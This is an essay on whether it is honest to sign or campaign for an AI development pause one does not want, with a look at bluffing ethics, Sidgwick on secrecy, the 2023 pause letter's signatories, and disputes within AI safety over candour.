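People do accept some insincere demands. Carr (1968), in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, argued that business has the ethics of a game, and that executives who won't play by its rules put themselves at a serious disadvantage. He compared bluffing in business to bluffing in poker, "which does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer." A campaigner might say the same about politics, because AI companies have lobbyists and billions of dollars and don't always reveal what they want.

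Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, describes a house seller who tells a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest price they will take, when they would take $80,000. Carson argues that this usually isn't a lie, since people who haggle don't vouch for the truth of such statements. He thinks it is usually all right to misstate your position if you have good reason to think the other side is doing so too, and usually wrong if you don't.

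The house seller would be delighted to get $90,000, but the tactical campaigner would be sorry to get a pause. The campaigner is more like a poker player who raises with a weak hand and dreads that somebody will call.

Sherwood rejects the comparison with games altogether. If everyone had really agreed that statements in a negotiation needn't be true, nobody would have any reason to listen to them, because the seller would in effect be adding that every word "may or may not be true". Bluffers rely on being believed, so they can't also claim that everybody has consented to the bluff. Bluffing is common. In one simulated negotiation that Sherwood describes, when one side asked about the expected length of a contract, 55 per cent of the MBA students on the other side lied, 43 per cent concealed the truth and 2 per cent told it. But people who expect to meet liars don't thereby agree to be lied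 to, any more than people who live in a dangerous district agree to be mugged.

Sherwood also points out that a poker game mostly affects the people at the table, while a business deal affects many others. If a drug company pays too much for a packaging machine, patients may pay more for their medicine. This objection is much stronger for an open letter, because most of the people it is meant to influence aren't part of any negotiation. If AI companies exaggerate their precautions, campaigners might be entitled to bluff them under Carson's rule. But the campaigners would still have no excuse for misleading the voters, volunteers and legislators who read the same letter and haven't bluffed anybody.

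A defender of the tactical call could cite Alan Strudler, one of the philosophers Sherwood argues with, who thinks an untrue statement in a negotiation can signal how strongly the speaker feels. Some political slogans work this way. When a crowd shouts that somebody should jail all the bankers, few listeners take it as a policy proposal. If everyone heard "Pause AI" as "We are very alarmed", a person who chanted it without wanting a pause would mislead nobody. But readers had good reason to take the 2023 letter literally, because it specified a minimum length for the pause, named the model that new systems must not surpass, and called for governments to step in if companies refused.

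### Why sincerity matters in public argument

Schwartzman (2010), in *The Sincerity of Public Reason*, argues that people should sincerely believe the justifications they give in public for political decisions. His main argument is that public discussion lets people learn from one another's reasons and make better decisions, but only if somebody actually holds those reasons. People learn little from a discussion when they all expect each other to be arguing tactically.

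A signature is especially easy to devalue in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a particular expert wants a pause, and that experts sign the letter 90 per cent of the time if they want one and 10 per cent of the time if they don't. Seeing the expert's signature should make the official 90 per cent sure that the expert wants a pause. But if the official learns that half of the experts who oppose a pause sign anyway, for tactical reasons, the signature should make the official only 64 per cent sure. It then raises the official's confidence by 14 points instead of 40, so experts who meant what they signed lose about two thirds of their influence because of other people's tactical signing.

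*The trouble with being earnest (2006)* takes a less favourable view of sincerity and asks whether prizing it improves political debate. Reactions to the 2023 letter gave some reason for doubt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted the law professor James Grimmelmann, who thought a pause was a good idea but called Musk's signature "deeply hypocritical" because Tesla had fought hard against accountability for its self-driving cars. Readers who focused on Musk's motives would not have learned whether a pause was sensible. An argument is equally good or bad whoever makes it, but a signature carries weight only because of who the signatory is and what they believe, so it carries much less if they don't believe what the letter says.

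An older objection is that deceiving people treats them as tools. Kant held that we should never treat people merely as means, and one of his examples was a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. The lender hasn't agreed to what is really happening, because he doesn't know about it. A volunteer who gives up her weekends to march for a pause is in a similar position if the organiser privately hopes there will never be one. She is working for a goal she hasn't chosen and might well reject. Companies have less to complain about, since they can afford to investigate whether campaigners mean what they say.

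Someone who thinks AI could kill everybody may reply that a few misled volunteers hardly matter. Sherwood accepts that it can be right to lie when the stakes are high enough, as when a murderer at the door asks where his intended victim is hiding. But that lie is very likely to save a life, and nothing else will. An insincere signature is unlikely to save anybody, and the tactical campaigner could have made the moderate's demand instead.

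### Sidgwick on acts that are right only in secret

A consequentialist can't condemn the tactical campaigner on principle, and Sidgwick described circumstances in which consequentialism might even approve. He began with the easy case of a secret ballot, where a voter may lie to somebody who asks how they voted. The reasons for lying apply equally to every voter, so the voter can be glad for everyone to follow the same rule. If people stop believing what anyone says about their vote, that only makes the ballot more secret.

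Other acts do good only as long as few people do them. Sidgwick couldn't prove that such acts are always wrong, but he thought they could rarely be justified and that lying was unlikely to be one of the exceptions. Celibacy can safely be allowed, because knowing that it is allowed doesn't weaken other people's wish to marry. But the habit of telling the truth depends on people believing that lying is wrong, and that belief would weaken if everyone agreed that people may lie whenever they like. A tactical call for a pause is like lying in this way, since it works only while most people who demand something want it.

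Sidgwick nevertheless concluded that it might be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. He added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret." But he saw strong reasons to discourage such acts. He thought that people are already too inclined to hide their wrongdoing, and that hiding things damages a person's habit of telling the truth.

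Many philosophers think this conclusion counts against consequentialism. Kant held that an act that affects other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only by hiding the principle behind it. John Rawls required a society's principles of justice to be ones everybody can know about and still accept. Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors, because it suits an elite that rules by a morality it hides from everyone else. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They accept that consequentialism sometimes recommends secrecy, but argue that we can have good reason to accept the theory while disapproving of some of its implications.

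The tactical call fails the publicity test. Its principle would be something like "I demand a pause, which I hope you will refuse, so that companies get nervous". If campaigners said that publicly, companies would stop being nervous and voters would feel cheated.

It does little better by Sidgwick's standard, because campaigners can't count on secrecy. A single signatory who tells nobody can probably keep the secret, but one more name on a long list achieves almost nothing. To achieve more, tactical campaigners would have to recruit one another, and each recruit could reveal the plan to a journalist or on a public forum.

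If it came out that some campaigners never wanted the pause they demanded, other AI safety advocates would suffer too. Opponents of regulation already accuse advocates of spreading fear for their own purposes. They would now have a real example, and they would surely use it against people who had only ever asked for safety tests. The risk of exposure also grows as the campaign succeeds, because journalists take more interest in the motives of people who seem about to get their way.

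### Why people signed the 2023 letter

Scott Alexander thought the 2023 letter was such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it. He wrote that people had signed it to express support for one of the positions it compromised between. If he was right, thousands of people signed a demand they didn't really support.

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories of the letter, heard from 37 and spoke to 21 of those. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk, and one had not read the whole letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he saw from its main signatories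 that it might have a public impact.

Others did want what the letter asked for. The software developer Simon Mendelsohn thought slower development would give humanity more time to prepare, and James Koppel thought it was unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4. So Alexander exaggerated when he wrote that nobody supported the demand. Several signatories wanted some kind of slowdown and accepted the letter as the closest available option. Joseph Kwon said he would be happy if it drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. Peter Reiner, who thought a pause would be wise, hoped the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious.

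Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, came closest to signing for tactical reasons. He neither expected nor hoped for a six-month pause, and he didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. He wanted regulators to have the power to inspect how companies train their models, and he thought the letter was the only way to attract so much attention. Neither he nor anyone else Struckman and Kupiec quote said that a pause would be harmful. The sample is small, though, and consists of people willing to answer a stranger's email. Somebody who had signed a demand they considered dangerous would have had good reason not to reply.

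Company heads don't seem to have been misled. Mollman reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said within days that the people behind the letter had probably intended it as a conversation starter. Newspaper readers were more likely to be misled. Most people understand that a joint letter is a compromise and that signatories may dislike some of its sentences, but they expect signatories to agree with its main demand. A headline about experts calling for a pause encourages that assumption. Struckman and Kupiec believed that the experts' names gave the letter the credibility that made it famous, and that the public lumped nearly all of them together as supporters.

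In the signatories' defence, many of them explained themselves under their own names within weeks, Musk on a stage, and no scandal followed. This is mild evidence that the public forgives people who sign a demand they don't expect to succeed, or who would have preferred a different one, but it isn't evidence of how the public would treat people who demanded something they thought would do harm.

### Keeping quiet about wanting a pause

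Within AI safety, the angriest argument about honesty has been about the opposite behaviour, where people who want a pause ask for something milder. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe complain that many people privately think all progress towards general AI should stop, but advocate weaker policies in public so that politicians will take them seriously. They call this lying for personal gain, and argue that people who hide their beliefs, knowing that others will be misled, are lying whatever their motives. They say it made their own work harder, because people kept telling them that few others in AI safety wanted a stop. Their main example was the scaling policies that companies were then adopting, which they thought were making continued development look acceptable.

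The most popular reply was that this isn't what people normally mean by lying, and that advocating a second-best policy isn't dishonest. A person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as they don't pretend to be against $20. Another commenter worried that Leahy and Gabe's standard would lead people to treat honest disagreement as secret dishonesty, when perhaps many people didn't call for a stop because they didn't want one.

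In the wage example, a worwho wants $20 and asks for $15 would be pleased to get $15. But the tactical campaigner is like an economist who demands $20 despite believing it would put people out of work.

Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, distinguishes sincerity from candour, which explains why the two cases feel so different. Sincere judges believe the reasons they give for a decision, while candid judges also disclose other things they had in mind. Schwartzman argues that candour may be desirable but that sincerity is enough for a judge's decision to be legitimate. By this standard, the people whom Leahy and Gabe accuse may lack candour, but they are sincere if they want the policies they advocate. The tactical campaigner is insincere, which is worse than lacking candour.

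Silence is harder to defend when somebody asks a direct question. Legislators who have asked about extinction have a stronger claim to a full answer than readers of a paper on testing standards. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and so did Altman. When another witness pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman spoke of "significant harm to the world". One commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay considered this a lie of omission.

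Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid the problem in *We're Not Ready* by publishing what he thought. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would pause now, under global regulation. But he wasn't sure that he should advocate a pause, because campaigners might get a partial one instead. He thought a legislated American moratorium with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, but that a pause resting on executive orders the next president would probably cancel would be bad. He also feared that people might take his silence for opposition, and he didn't want to be an obstacle if support for a pause turned out to be larger than it seemed. He thought at least someone should campaign for one, if only to find out how far the public would go.

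Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. One reader wondered whether these ties had influenced his preference for scaling policies over an immediate pause. The suspicion was reasonable, but readers could raise it only because he had stated both his interests and his opinion.

Leahy and Gabe had accused the alignment researcher Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence" on the subject. At about the same time, Christiano set out his views, including that a good enough pause would remove the danger. One reader wanted people to say so loudly and publicly. Another researcher agreed with Christiano about the pause but disagreed with the reader. This researcher argued that movements harm themselves when they force scientists to endorse the most extreme policy on the grounds that it would work in theory. Ending capitalism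 might stop climate change, for example, but requiring every climate scientist to demand it wouldn't help the climate movement.

The first reader answered that a writer can say a pause would solve the problem without endorsing a campaign for one, and can name the policy they think most practical in the same statement. The researcher doubted that the general public would follow so much nuance. The reader then settled for including that nuance in every detailed policy document and leaving it out of slogans.

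This seems a sensible compromise. A rule that everyone in AI safety must endorse a pause would also produce signatures from people who sign because their colleagues expect it, and those signatures are worth the least. Someone else in the discussion made a distinction that makes the rule unnecessary. People who keep quiet about a pause only because they think it unlikely are withholding something others would like to know, but people who oppose a pause because they think governments would carry it out badly have no duty to pretend to support one.

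### Honest demands, and what they give up

People who think a pause would be bad can still pressure AI companies honestly, but they have to choose a demand that fits their reasons.

| Demand | Who can honestly make it | Pressure it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A pause if all rivals stop too | People who object only to some companies or countries pausing alone | A company can agree for free while it expects its rivals to refuse |
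| A pause when a model fails a stated test | People who think a pause now would come too early | Companies that think they are far from the trigger needn't change anything yet |
| Talks about a treaty | People who don't know whether governments could agree on a good one | Governments can talk for years |
| The safety measure itself, such as outside testing | Anyone who wants the measure, including people who oppose every pause | Companies no longer fear for their main business, and newspapers take less interest |

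Nora Belrose, who expects even a global pause to do harm, could honestly make only the last of these demands. A supporter of Nick Bostrom's plan to pause shortly before release could also honestly demand a stated test.

Karnofsky thought that many more people can agree to a conditional demand than to an immediate one, including those who think dangerous AI is decades away. People can agree on one trigger for a pause without ruling out others, so campaigners can ask for stricter triggers later. The danger is that governments might treat the companies' own conditions as sufficient and never pass a law. To prevent this, Karnofsky proposed that supporters of conditional pauses say openly that they expect regulation to be necessary and stricter than those conditions.

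Someone who signs a letter demanding a pause could publish a statement with their signature saying that they want outside testing and would oppose a halt. That would be honest, but most newspapers would print the name and leave out the statement. The organisers might also not want a signatory who disagrees with the letter's main demand.

An ultimatum keeps more of the pressure than any demand in the table. A researcher could announce that they will support a pause unless companies let in outside evaluators by June. This is sincere if the researcher thinks a pause would be bad but carrying on without evaluators would be worse. The companies can also avoid the threat by doing something useful. A researcher who thinks a pause would be worse than carrying on without evaluators can't honestly make the threat. They would be like Kavka's defender, who has to threaten something it would be wrong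 to do, except that they would have no nuclear attack to prevent.
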